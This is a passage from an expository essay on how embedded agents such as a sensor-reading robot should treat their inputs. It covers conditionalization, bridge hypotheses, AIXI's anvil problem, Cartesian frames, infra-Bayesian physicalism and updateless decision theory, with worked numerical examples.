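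In Beddor's example, it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and a look out of the window gives the right impression in 90% of them. Someone whose credence in rain starts at 0.5 and who sees what looks like rain should raise it to 0.9, because it is raining in 90% of the situations in which it looks that way. More generally, the most reliable prior for a claim is the proportion of relevant situations in which it is true. If an agent has that prior and its observation propositions are true and form a partition, conditionalizing is the most reliable way to respond to them. If its prior is far from those proportions, conditionalizing may be very unreliable, even though the agent expects it to work well.

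When the observation propositions overlap, Beddor leaves two options open. One is Schoenfield's rule, and the other comes from Meehan and Zhang (2025), who require that an agent's response to E depend only on E, not on what else it could have learned. Among update rules that meet this condition, conditionalization has the highest total expected accuracy across all situations in which the agent learns only truths.

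On Beddor's view, the robot with the faulty cable is justified in setting its credence in an obstacle to 0.477 when its memory holds a 1, because that is how often an obstacle is present in such cases. An identical robot in a warehouse full of shiny floors would not be justified in doing the same. Internalists have long objected to this feature of reliabilism, since it seems unfair to fault someone whom a demon has deceived without leaving any trace. The problem matters less to a designer, who can test the sensor in the building where the robot will work.

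### What false certainty costs

Under squared error, an agent with credence x when the evidence supports p adds (x − p)² to its expected error, so small mistakes add very little. If the robot treats "the sensor sent a 1" as certain and ignores the cable and copying faults, its credence in an obstacle will be 0.5 when it should be 0.477. Averaged over all its readings, this adds about 0.0001 to its error. After three ones in a row, its credence will be 0.988 when it should be 0.984, assuming the faults are independent. An engineer could reasonably decide that modelling these faults isn't worth the trouble.

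Rounding up to certainty is sometimes the best option an agent has. Isaacs and Russell consider an agent that can give a certain claim only the credences 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose its evidence supports the claim to degree 0.8. Under squared error, it should expect an error of 0.25 from a credence of 0.5 and only 0.2 from a credence of 1, so it does better to be certain. Another strictly proper measure is the negative logarithm of the credence the agent gave to the truth. On that measure, certainty in a falsehood has an infinite error, so the agent should choose 0.5. Schwarz thinks all three credences are wrong and the agent ought to have 0.8. By contrast, he thinks an agent with an imperfect sensor can be fully rational.

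Ignoring the cable's faults does little harm only if they are rare and independent of one another. The stuck register's faults were neither, and they left the robot with credence 0.988 in an obstacle instead of 0.1. Its expected squared error is then about 0.88, compared with 0.09 for a robot that had never switched its sensor on.

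## Bridge hypotheses: linking inputs to a world that contains the agent

The stuck register did so much harm because the designer had decided in advance what a 1 in memory meant. The robot could instead take its record of ones and zeros as given and form bridge hypotheses, which are uncertain claims about which physical events produced that record.

A sensor model can form part of a bridge, but a bridge must also specify which physical things the inputs come from. Suppose the robot has a sensor on each side and gives credence 0.01 to a technician having swapped their cables. It passes a spot that it knows has an obstacle on the left and nothing on the right, and receives a 0 on the left input and a 1 on the right. If the wiring is correct, both sensors made an error, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If the cables are swapped, both sensors worked, which has probability 0.81. The odds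 on a swap rise from 1:99 to 81:99, a credence of 0.45. The same result at a second such spot raises the credence to about 0.985. The robot remains certain that its left input was 0 while changing its credence about which sensor that input came from.

The robot that conditionalizes on "there is an obstacle" whenever it receives a signal also has a bridge hypothesis, but that hypothesis is fixed. Its designer has to be right about the hardware from the start, and the hypothesis has to remain correct after every repair and upgrade.

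### Cai and the coloured tiles

Rob Bensinger illustrates the idea with Cai, an imaginary agent whose only input is colours, received in groups of four. Its record so far is CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai wants to predict the next group.

Cai assumes it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, grey or black, and changes according to laws that involve only the tiles directly beside, above and below it. Cai guesses that the four colours in a group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It never sees the corner tiles, so it has to infer them.

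Hypothesis A has a very simple bridge: black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. Its physical laws are more complicated.

- Grey and white neighbours exchange shades, so the grey tile turns white and any white tile next to it turns grey.
- As an exception, a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

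Hypothesis B needs only the first of these laws, without the exception, but it has a more complicated bridge, in which a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

Under both hypotheses the centre tile and the bottom row stay black. The table gives the other five tiles in the order west, top left, north, top right, east, with w for white, g for grey and b for black.

| Group | Colours | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
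|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w w g | w w w w g |
| 2 | CYYY | w w w g w | w w w g w |
| 3 | CYCM | w w b w g | w w g w g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w w g w | w g w g w |
| 5, predicted | CYCM under A, CMCM under B | w w b w g | g w g w g |

The two hypotheses have agreed about every colour so far, although they have disagreed about the tiles since the third group. The fifth group will distinguish them, because under B a grey tile is about to appear in the west. Until then, Cai can compare them only by how plausible they were to begin with.

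### One budget for laws and bridge

Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose A's laws take 40 bits to write down and its bridge 10, while B's laws take 15 and its bridge 20. B looks far better on its laws and A looks far better on its bridge. But Cai's laws predict no colours without a bridge, and its bridge predicts none without laws, so the natural thing to weigh is the pair:

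weight = 2^−(bits for the laws + bits for the bridge)

A comes to 50 bits and B to 35, so B starts with about 33,000 times A's weight.

This depends on counting both kinds of bit equally. If each bit of bridge counted three times, A would come to 70 and B to 75, and the odds would favour A by 32 to 1. Bensinger (2014) warns in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that permanently separating physical from bridge hypotheses is risky, because a designer may penalize complexity wrongly on one side. If the penalty on bridges is too small, Cai can believe that the universe is a single apricot, joined to its experience by a bridge that lists every colour Cai will ever see. If the penalty is too large, Cai will conclude that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta patches, because that needs almost no bridge.

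With equal counting, the apricot hypothesis eventually needs more bits than B. Four fields, each in one of three colours, allow 81 combinations, so a list needs about 6.3 bits for each group. If the apricot itself takes 5 bits, the hypothesis needs about 30 bits to cover the first four groups, which is fewer than B's 35. By the tenth group it needs about 68, while B still needs 35.

### An anvil above the computer

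Naturalized induction is an unfinished theory of how an agent should learn about a world in which its own computations are physical processes. Bensinger argues that Solomonoff induction could not be that theory even with unlimited computing power, because it has only one, fixed bridge hypothesis: the agent's next input is whatever symbol the correct program prints next. Programs can model the world behind the inputs in any way, but they all produce inputs by this same rule.

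If an agent of this kind considers dropping an anvil on its own computer, it can only predict which inputs would follow, and in the usual version the inputs continue under every hypothesis. It can likewise consider a pill that would erase its memories only in terms of the inputs that come afterwards.

Bensinger argues that admitting programs that halt would not solve the problem, because a halting program needs extra instructions and no experience can favour it. An agent that is still receiving inputs has never seen them end. If the instruction "halt when the anvil lands" takes 20 bits, a program that includes it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it. Both programs predict the same inputs until the anvil lands, so the agent's experience never changes this ratio.

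The theory does have a way to represent an ending. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the standard mathematical version, in which the probabilities of the possible next symbols may sum to less than 1. If a 0 has probability 0.6 and a 1 has probability 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no further symbol comes. Such an agent can give an ending some probability, but nothing in its record connects endings with anvils.

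Bridge hypotheses could connect what an agent knows about physics to predictions about its own inputs. An agent can learn from ordinary inputs what anvils do to computers. If its bridge hypothesis ties its inputs to one particular computer, it can predict that those inputs will stop when an anvil destroys that computer. Bensinger says that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should specify when a physical state corresponds to no data at all. The agent has to form that belief in advance because it can't update after it is destroyed.

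### Could a Cartesian learner manage anyway?

Many readers of Bensinger's posts thought AIXI could learn to avoid danger without any idea of death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, which he wrote partly as a dialogue, a character called Xia suggests training the agent with rewards. The trainer would lower AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and raise it as it backs away from a volcano.

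Bensinger objected that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. A commenter answered that this is true for every agent. The commenter added that a preference for short programs helps AIXI, because "damage to this body lowers the reward" is a shorter rule than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks but makes an exception for anvils.

The dialogue also considers a scanner that feeds the states of the agent's transistors back to it as further inputs. The agent could then learn in detail how its hardware works and how the hardware's states correlate with its other inputs. Bensinger thinks the agent would still fail to see what drastic damage or an upgrade would do to its reasoning.

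A harder case for him comes from a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, who imagined an agent running on several machines in different places. Each time a machine is destroyed, the agent stops getting data from that place and can no longer act there. It can learn this regularity like any other, and the natural extrapolation is that losing every machine would leave it with only blank inputs and actions that have no effect. An endless run of blanks is not strictly the same as having no inputs, but an agent that wants reward has the same reason to avoid both. The commenter allowed that the agent might still behave irrationally about other changes to itself, such as cutting the cables between its machines.

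An agent on a single machine has no such history to extrapolate from. Watching an identical twin be destroyed wouldn't provide one, because the twin's destruction is just another input to the survivor. Another reader pointed out that most people have believed in an immaterial soul and managed well enough. But people also feel pain when they injure themselves, and AIXI has nothing similar unless its designers build it into the reward.

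For the robot in the corridor, the objection is weak when applied to everyday faults such as dust on the lens, because a program can simulate them. It is stronger for events that cut off all later inputs or alter the agent's computation. Even in those cases, it shows only that AIXI isn't guaranteed to protect its hardware, not that AIXI would drop the anvil.

### Doing without a bridge

If an agent obeys the same physics as its surroundings and fully understands both, it might seem to need no bridge hypothesis, because its description of the world would already include its inputs along with other events.

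Bensinger partly agrees. Such an agent could stop thinking of its inputs as fundamentally different from everything else, but it would still have to represent them separately from its hypotheses, because inputs cause updates to hypotheses. Cai would see colours but expect nothing if it had no hypotheses, and its beliefs would never change if it had no inputs. Even with both, it couldn't use the colours it saw without a bridge between them.

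A commenter on the post described an agent that keeps no separate record of its inputs and represents each perception directly as a change in its model of the world. The corridor robot could work this way if it simply marked an obstacle on its map whenever it received a signal. But someone has to choose which signal makes which change. That choice is a bridge built into the robot's wiring, and the robot can't question it because nothing in its model represents it. Another commenter had developed a formal model in which the agent starts with an innate picture of reality that already contains bridging rules, and relates all its later theories to that picture. This also builds in the bridge at the start, but the later theories can differ from the innate one.

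Bensinger knew of only one candidate for avoiding bridge hypotheses, updateless decision theory, and said he didn't understand it well enough to judge. An agent that follows this theory chooses once, in advance, which action to take after each possible sequence of inputs, and doesn't update its beliefs. One defender explained how this might make a separate bridge hypothesis unnecessary. The agent considers a program for the whole world and tries to prove how that program would behave if the agent's own code implemented a given policy. To find a proof, it has to find the places in the world that depend on its code, which also locates its inputs and outputs.

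A critic answered that nobody had explained how an agent would recognize those places. The theory also still relies on inputs, even though it removes updating, because the policy is a rule for responding to sequences of inputs.

### Does a bridge need a bridge?

Suppose the robot suspects that the 1s in its record come from the voltage in a particular register. It can check the register with a voltmeter, but the reading arrives as another entry in the record, and the robot needs another bridge hypothesis to connect that entry with a voltage. If every bridge hypothesis needed another to support it, the robot could never start.

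The agent can start because it doesn't have to establish one bridge before using the next. Each of its hypotheses combines an account of the world with a single bridge for the whole record, including the voltmeter readings. A hypothesis gains or loses credence according to how probable it makes that record. If the voltmeter and the register agree a hundred times, hypotheses on which both report the same voltage become more credible relative to those on which one is faulty. A hypothesis on which both are wrong in matching ways can survive, but it usually needs extra bits to explain the match.

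An agent that tries to represent itself completely may face a second regress, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on. One reader objected that some programs print their own source code, so a complete self-description can be finite. Another replied that source code leaves out the changing contents of memory and registers. The agent's inputs are among those contents, so the omission matters here. But a bridge hypothesis needs much less than a complete self-description, since it only has to identify the record of inputs and describe what writes to it.

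A bridge can also allow for changes to the record after the robot writes it, but the robot then takes the record's current contents as given. If it doubted those too, it would need a further record of what it had just read, and bridge hypotheses can't end that regress. Bridge hypotheses start from entries much like Schwarz's tags. The entry "cyan", for example, describes nothing in Cai's grid until a bridge connects it with a shade.

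### When AIXI predicts its own actions

Later formal work has mostly kept the input record unchanged and modified the hypotheses. In standard AIXI, a candidate program is given the agent's actions and predicts only the percepts (observations and rewards). Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, in which the program also produces the actions. The agent predicts the next percept by conditioning on the whole history and the action it is considering.

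If a robot models its actions and signals jointly, its own actions become evidence. Suppose it gives credence 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, its software brakes with probability 0.9, and a particular signal follows braking with probability 0.8. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. If the robot treats its actions as coming from outside the model, braking leaves both credences at 0.5, and it expects the signal with probability 0.5. Under the joint model, braking raises its credence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, and the probability of the signal becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

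Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them is guaranteed to describe its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what its model can learn in the worst case, when an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns one of the simplest environments, in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint model gives the percepts so far approaches 0 as the sequence grows. Standard AIXI's model can't fail this way because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which gives every percept probability 1, so the total probability never falls below a fixed positive number. So no constant c above 0 guarantees that the joint model gives the percepts at least c times the probability that the standard model does. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture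 that the guarantee fails in the other direction too.

The result rests on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before. No computer program can generate the sequences that cause the problem. Joint AIXI might never choose actions that produce them, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

The positive result requires normalization, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they sum to 1. For example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The normalized model learns every deterministic environment in the class that standard AIXI considers. The probability it gives to the actual next percept tends to 1 for any sequence of actions, as long as the percepts never stop.

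The theorem doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as a corridor with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think the underlying result probably doesn't extend to such environments, but this is an open question. They would also like a guarantee that learning is fast. Normalization is a drawback in the anvil case, because once the probabilities of the next symbols sum to 1, no probability is left for the possibility that no symbol comes.

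Other variants avoid the adversary by including the agent's own behaviour among its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI gives its hypotheses access to an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the machines that consult it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation. Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment but keeps its beliefs about the two separate.

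In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine joint prediction with oracles. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a single model that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. They construct a set of hypotheses that includes universes containing agents of the same kind. If the true universe is in the set, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. They mainly study how several such agents predict one another and cooperate.

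The agent's relation to its inputs hardly changes, because it still conditionalizes on each percept as given. A hypothesized universe can contain a faulty sensor, but the update does not allow for the possibility that the agent has misread its own percept.

Treating actions as evidence can also keep such an agent from collecting inputs that would correct it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it can believe that any departure from its current policy would be a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. It then never departs from the policy and never learns that the belief is false. Similarly, a robot that believed this about using a voltmeter would never use one to test its bridge hypothesis.

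Meulemans and colleagues also set out requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence. They explicitly leave out cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, so their model doesn't cover a pill that changes how someone thinks.

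## Agent models in which inputs are not basic

Joint AIXI and its relatives still begin with a stream of percepts that the agent accepts as given. Other models either derive an agent's inputs from something more basic or give inputs a different role.

### Rows, columns and worlds

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, begins with choices. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, defines a Cartesian frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that combines one of each into a possible world:

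a · e = w

A small Cartesian frame can be written as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds as entries. The definition of a frame doesn't use inputs, outputs or time.

In Garrabrant's main example, someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her frame has two rows, "always carry" and "never carry", if she has to decide without seeing the weather, and four rows if she can look out the window first.

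| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Let S be a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. S is observable if, for any two rows a and b, the table has a row c that copies a inside S and b outside it. In symbols, for every column e:

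c · e = a · e if c · e is in S, and c · e = b · e if it is not

If a is "always carry" and b is "never carry", the row "carry only if it rains" matches a in rain and b in sun. Every other pair also has a matching row, because the table contains every combination of an action in rain and an action in sun. Rain is therefore observable. It isn't observable in the two-row frame, which has no row for carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it at home in sun.

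On this definition, an agent observes something if it can make its choices depend on that thing. The agent has no observation proposition and no credences, so it can't be certain of anything false.

### A sensor that misreads

Now suppose she can't see outside and relies on a rain sensor, which displays "wet" or "dry" and is sometimes wrong. Each world specifies the display, as well as the weather and whether she carries the umbrella. To save space, the table shows only whether she carries it.

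| | Rain, "wet" | Rain, "dry" | Sun, "wet" | Sun, "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never carry | no | no | no | no |
| Carry only on "wet" | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carry only on "dry" | no | yes | no | yes |

Rain is no longer observable. To copy "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun, she would need a row that goes yes, yes, no, no, which she lacks because she can't act differently in two columns with the same display. But the display is observable, since the four rows cover every combination of an action on "wet" and an action on "dry".

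A frame contains no probabilities, so rain is unobservable whether the sensor misreads once in a million years or half the time. This definition doesn't allow for partial or approximate inputs, though Garrabrant hopes the theory will lead to them.

Garrabrant shows that an observable set stays observable after columns are removed from the table. Removing columns can also make other sets observable. If a designer deletes the two columns in which the sensor misreads, rain becomes observable again. The corridor robot's designer did much the same by pairing a signal with "there is an obstacle", which left out the possibility of a signal without an obstacle.

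In a frame, an input is therefore about whatever the agent's choices can depend on without exception. If the corridor robot's frame has columns for false alarms, the input can't be about the obstacle. Columns for cable faults also rule out what the sensor sent, and columns for copying errors rule out what reached the register. "The memory holds a 1" remains observable as long as the software always acts on what the memory holds. The agent can't be wrong about an observable, but only because the definition excludes anything it could be wrong about. A designer still has to ask whether the frame has a column for everything that can happen in the corridor.

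### The level of description

The answer also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If the worlds in the umbrella example include only the weather and the umbrella, no set of worlds corresponds to the display. Rain is still unobservable, so the woman observes nothing of interest, even though she checks the sensor every morning.

Adding detail can also make something unobservable. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, also from 2020, Garrabrant imagines an AI system that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Working this out heats the hardware. The system can work it out and answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also give either answer without thinking, whether it stays cool or heats itself up for no reason.

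Primality is observable if the worlds record only whether the number is prime and whether the answer is right, but not if they also record the system's temperature. Suppose the system can say "prime" without thinking or say "not prime" without thinking. To observe primality, it would also need an option that matches the first for primes and the second for other numbers. That would mean always giving the right answer while staying cool, which the system can't do.

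The display in the umbrella example has the same problem if the worlds record the two seconds the woman spends looking at it. "Carry only on 'wet'" then differs from "always carry" even when the display shows "wet", because only the first involves looking.

Garrabrant points out that an agent following a conditional policy differs internally from one following a constant policy, and that observability requires a description that omits this difference. A complete physical description would presumably include it. A robot made of atoms may therefore have no inputs at the most detailed level of description, and a designer who talks about "the input" has already chosen a less detailed level.

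### Observing without perceiving

Observability can be very unlike perception. An agent with only one row, such as a rock, observes everything, including next week's weather, because that row is the only one it would ever need to copy. Garrabrant also considers a frame in which a meteor may hit the Earth before the agent is born. The agent can "observe" whether the meteor hits, because its choice makes no difference if it does.

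At the other extreme, an agent can't observe anything it controls. Suppose the woman could observe whether she carries an umbrella. She would then need a row that copies "never carry" in worlds where she carries it and "always carry" in worlds where she doesn't. In that row, she would carry the umbrella exactly when she doesn't, which is impossible. Similarly, if a frame counts overwriting its own register among a robot's choices, the robot controls what the register holds and so can't observe it.

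In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present the theory to philosophers as a generalization of the decision matrix. Its most basic assumption is that the agent can freely choose among a set of acts. Each way of dividing the world into agent and environment gives a different frame. They use a corporation to illustrate how one agent can contain others. The company as a whole controls what its sales department does. In the frame of the finance department, a separate agent within the company, sales is part of the environment, so finance may be able to observe what sales does.

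The theory explains how such frames are related but doesn't determine which one to use. It therefore takes the frame as given, including the boundary, the list of columns and the level of detail. Such a model can describe an agent's inputs precisely, but the agent can't use it to discover that the person who drew the table left out a column.

### Which programs does the universe run?

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel replace the observation with a claim about computation. Their agent knows its own program, G, which takes a history of past actions and observations and returns the agent's next action. The agent considers hypotheses about the whole universe and about which histories the universe runs G on. If the universe runs G on a history that ends in a 1, then it contains an agent that has received a 1.

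Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the physical state of the universe. No part of the physical state is labeled as input, so the agent needs no separate bridge hypothesis. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs by checking whether the physical state depends on their outputs.

In the simplest case, one program returns either "brake" or "go", and a hypothesis gives these probabilities for what happens to a robot's wheels.

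| Output of the program | Wheels stop | Wheels keep turning |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Whatever the program returns, the wheels stop with probability at least 0.2 and keep turning with probability at least 0.1. So 0.3 of the probability could come from causes unrelated to the program, such as a flat battery, while the other 0.7 depends on the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that this 0.3 overlap is the highest possible probability that the universe isn't running the program. If the two rows were identical, the universe might not be running it at all.

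The result gives only a lower bound on which programs the universe runs, because a more detailed description might reveal others. For example, the wheels might stop whichever output a program returns, while the temperature of a chip still depends on that output. The agent can therefore be sure that some programs are running, but it can never be sure that a particular program isn't.

### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

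The table leaves open which output the program has and gives neither output a probability. A Bayesian agent would assign probabilities to both, but the bridge transform then stops being useful and implies, more or less, that every program is always running. A reply below the article illustrates the difficulty by asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2. Once the answer to 2 + 2 is settled, nobody can ask how the world would differ if it were something else, so the test for dependence cannot be applied.

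Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty that Kosoy and Appel use, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. An agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. This lets the agent leave open what programs output, including its own, which it has to do to compare different choices. The theory also suits embedded agents, which can't store a complete hypothesis about their universe.

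### Misreadings and forged memories

Suppose interference flips the robot's latest reading from 0 to 1 before G runs on it. The universe then runs G on a history that ends in 1, and interference is one possible explanation for that 1. As with Schwarz's tags, the robot hasn't accepted a false observation, though it may draw a bad conclusion if it assigns too low a probability to interference.

The theory treats a wholly invented past differently. Kosoy and Appel count a history as a real memory only if the universe also ran G on every earlier stage of it. When they evaluate a policy, they ignore what it does on histories that fail this test or conflict with a working computer. Their reason is that "learning requires trusting your own memory".

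They also argue that their agent would have more sensible expectations about its own sensors. For a Cartesian agent, "every pixel is black" is a very short description. So a hypothesis on which the world behaves normally until every pixel goes black, and then does something completely new, is almost as simple as the truth. Such an agent should be very unsure what will happen if someone throws a towel over its camera. A physicalist hypothesis would have to make the laws of physics change when one particular complicated object goes dark, which takes far more bits to describe.

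A Cartesian agent also takes its existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory such as evolution. A physicalist hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. Hypotheses without a copy have little influence on what the agent does, because its choice makes no difference if they are true.

Kosoy and Appel check the theory by proving that it agrees with the standard model when there is a Cartesian boundary. In that case, if an agent cares only about its own history and isn't running simulations of itself, each policy has the same expected loss in both models. They haven't yet proved that their agent learns well, which they would need to do to show that replacing observations improves on keeping them.

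The new starting point may also not be purely a fact about physics. If a hypothesis includes a claim about a program's output, the bridge transform automatically counts that claim as a fact about the physical world, so "the universe runs G on this history" looks partly like a claim about what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that once an agent has learned a hypothesis, its own physical state reflects the facts in that hypothesis, and other observers can recognize this. They leave a formal account for later work.

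The agent still takes its own program as given, along with a list of possible observations, its memory and a working computer. If a fault changed the robot's stored copy of G, the robot would search the universe for runs of the wrong program.

### No world worse than an empty one

The original theory puts an odd limit on what an agent can want, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. If the universe runs more programs, the agent's loss can't go up. In an example from the discussion below the article, an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room has to rank having neither as worst and having both as best. More generally, a selfish agent has to treat death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself.

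The principle follows from the one-sided limit. Suppose an agent wanted the universe not to run a miserable simulation. It could never establish that the simulation wasn't running, and it judges its choices by the worst case, so it would assume the simulation was running whatever it did. Its dislike of the simulation therefore couldn't affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people seem to have such preferences, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

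A non-monotonic version has to let the agent conclude that some programs aren't running. The simplest change is to count a program as running only as far as the hypothesis requires. The probability that the universe runs the braking program would then be exactly 0.7, instead of anything from 0.7 to 1, and an agent could prefer an empty universe to a miserable one. But a closer look might reveal programs that the agent had already ruled out, so new detail could contradict its earlier conclusions instead of refining them. Kosoy and Appel expect this to damage learning, though they say in a later addition to the article that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the monotonicity principle.

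This change affects what the agent can care about. It doesn't make observations a starting point again, since the agent would still locate itself by asking where its program runs.

### An input that selects a branch

In updateless decision theory, an agent receives inputs but does not treat them as evidence. Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A decision algorithm S receives an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. To choose the output, S considers programs that might describe the world, finds where they run S on X, and works out how they would continue for each output S might return. S can often ignore programs that never run it on X, but it never sets their probability to zero.

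McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version in which the agent makes its whole plan before any input arrives. For each policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the agent's probability that E would happen if it followed policy f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. When input X arrives, the agent returns f*(X) and doesn't need to calculate anything else. The online article *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with more familiar theories, in which the agent chooses the best action according to its beliefs after the input.

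The corridor robot has two possible inputs, a signal and silence. Suppose it has the usual sensor and the probability of an obstacle is 0.1. Hitting an obstacle costs $50, and stopping to check costs $10 whether or not anything is there. The robot can choose from four policies.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 0.1 × $50 = $5.00 |
| Always stop | $10.00 |
| Stop on a signal, go on silence | 0.18 × $10 + 0.01 × $50 = $2.30 |
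| Go on a signal, stop on silence | 0.09 × $50 + 0.82 × $10 = $12.70 |

The robot adopts the third policy. If a signal then arrives, it stops, without forming any belief about whether the sensor really signalled.

A robot that conditionalized would do the same. After a signal, its credence in an obstacle would be 0.5, so its expected cost would be $25 for going on and $10 for stopping. In the updateless calculation, going on after a signal adds $4.50 to the total expected cost, and stopping adds $1.80. These amounts are $25 and $10 multiplied by 0.18, the probability of a signal, so both calculations favour stopping.

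Dai makes a similar point with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI system has to state the probability that the ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score. The policy with the best average score always gives the proportion of red among the remaining balls, such as 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, which is the same answer a Bayesian would give.

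Updateless planning also handles the stuck register, provided the robot gave that fault some probability at the start. One possible input is three ones followed by a technician's report that the register was stuck. There is an obstacle in 10% of the possibilities that lead to this input, so going on costs $5 on average. Stopping costs $10, so the policy is to go on. A robot that conditionalized on "the register held a 1" would do the same.

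### When the two approaches disagree

Updating and updateless agents can choose differently when an agent's action on one input affects its outcome on another. In Dai's example, an AI system has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the system receives the input "heads" and can give the $100 away. If the coin lands tails, a predictor works out whether the system would have given the $100 away on the input "heads", and pays it $10,000 if so.

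If the predictor is always right, a policy of giving leaves the system with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100. The updateless system therefore gives the money away. A system that becomes certain of heads no longer gives any weight to tails, so it keeps the $100. Giving is still better on average with a less reliable predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.5% of the time and equally reliable about givers and refusers.

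The predictor may work by running the system's program on the input "heads" after the coin has landed tails. A system that treated this input as evidence would become certain of something false. In *Coherent Care*, Demski allows for such "false observations" and prefers a theory that can handle them. The updateless system uses "heads" only to select the branch to run, whichever way the coin landed.

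Someone who favours updating can reply that the system should become certain only that its program is running on the input "heads", not that the coin landed heads. If the predictor runs the program once after tails, that input occurs exactly once whichever way the coin lands, so the system can keep credence 0.5 in tails. It then also gives the money away if it cares about what happens outside the simulation.

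Demski describes a similar fix, in which the agent knows only that something *appears* to be the case and allows that the agent itself may be part of a prediction. But a predictor might work out the answer without running the program. In that case the input "heads" occurs only after the coin lands heads, so an updating system would keep its $100.

Some philosophers think the two approaches give different answers without conflicting, because one is for choosing the best policy and the other is for choosing the best action now. Demski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against one another. Refusing after heads saves $100 but costs the same agent $10,000 if the coin lands tails. He does allow that an agent might care only about what happens in the actual world, and that such an agent could reasonably refuse.

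Demski also admits that the theory needs a prior, because an agent's situation doesn't determine which policy was best beforehand. If the robot's prior gives false alarms zero probability, its policy will be as overconfident as that of a robot that conditionalizes on "there is an obstacle". The input can still lead to a bad action even though it can't be a false belief.

The updateless agent takes for granted the argument passed to its policy, the X in f*(X), but it can plan for its software misreading X. Suppose the software runs the wrong branch 10% of the time, independently of the sensor's errors. Stopping on a signal then costs $3.34 on average, which is still better than never stopping. If the software runs the wrong branch 30% of the time, the cost rises to $5.42, and the robot does better by ignoring its input and never stopping. In both cases, the software must run some branch, without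 checking whether it is the right one.

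## Must every reasoning system contain a Cartesian part?

All the designs described so far take something for granted, whether a history, a program, a record of inputs or the argument passed to a policy. Perhaps nobody has yet found a way to avoid this, or perhaps every reasoner needs a Cartesian part.

### An argument that it must

1. A system that learns has to change its state, and something has to cause the change.
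2. If the system updates by a rule, the rule takes an argument, a value that it combines with the old state to produce the new one: new state = u(old state, s).
3. The rule cannot doubt s in the step that uses s. A check on s would be another rule with an argument of its own.
4. So every learning system has a Cartesian part, a component that uses some value without representing that it might be mistaken.

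For example, a fault detector might pass s on only if two registers hold the same bit, but it would use both bits without checking them. Further detectors would have the same problem, and the robot has only finitely many parts.

A fifth step, that every learning system is therefore certain of something, is much harder to defend than the other four.

The first premise holds even when people learn just by thinking, as long as the cause can be internal. When someone works out that a large number is probably prime, each stage of her calculation uses the result of the stage before, from memory or from paper. So the unchecked value need not come from a sense organ.

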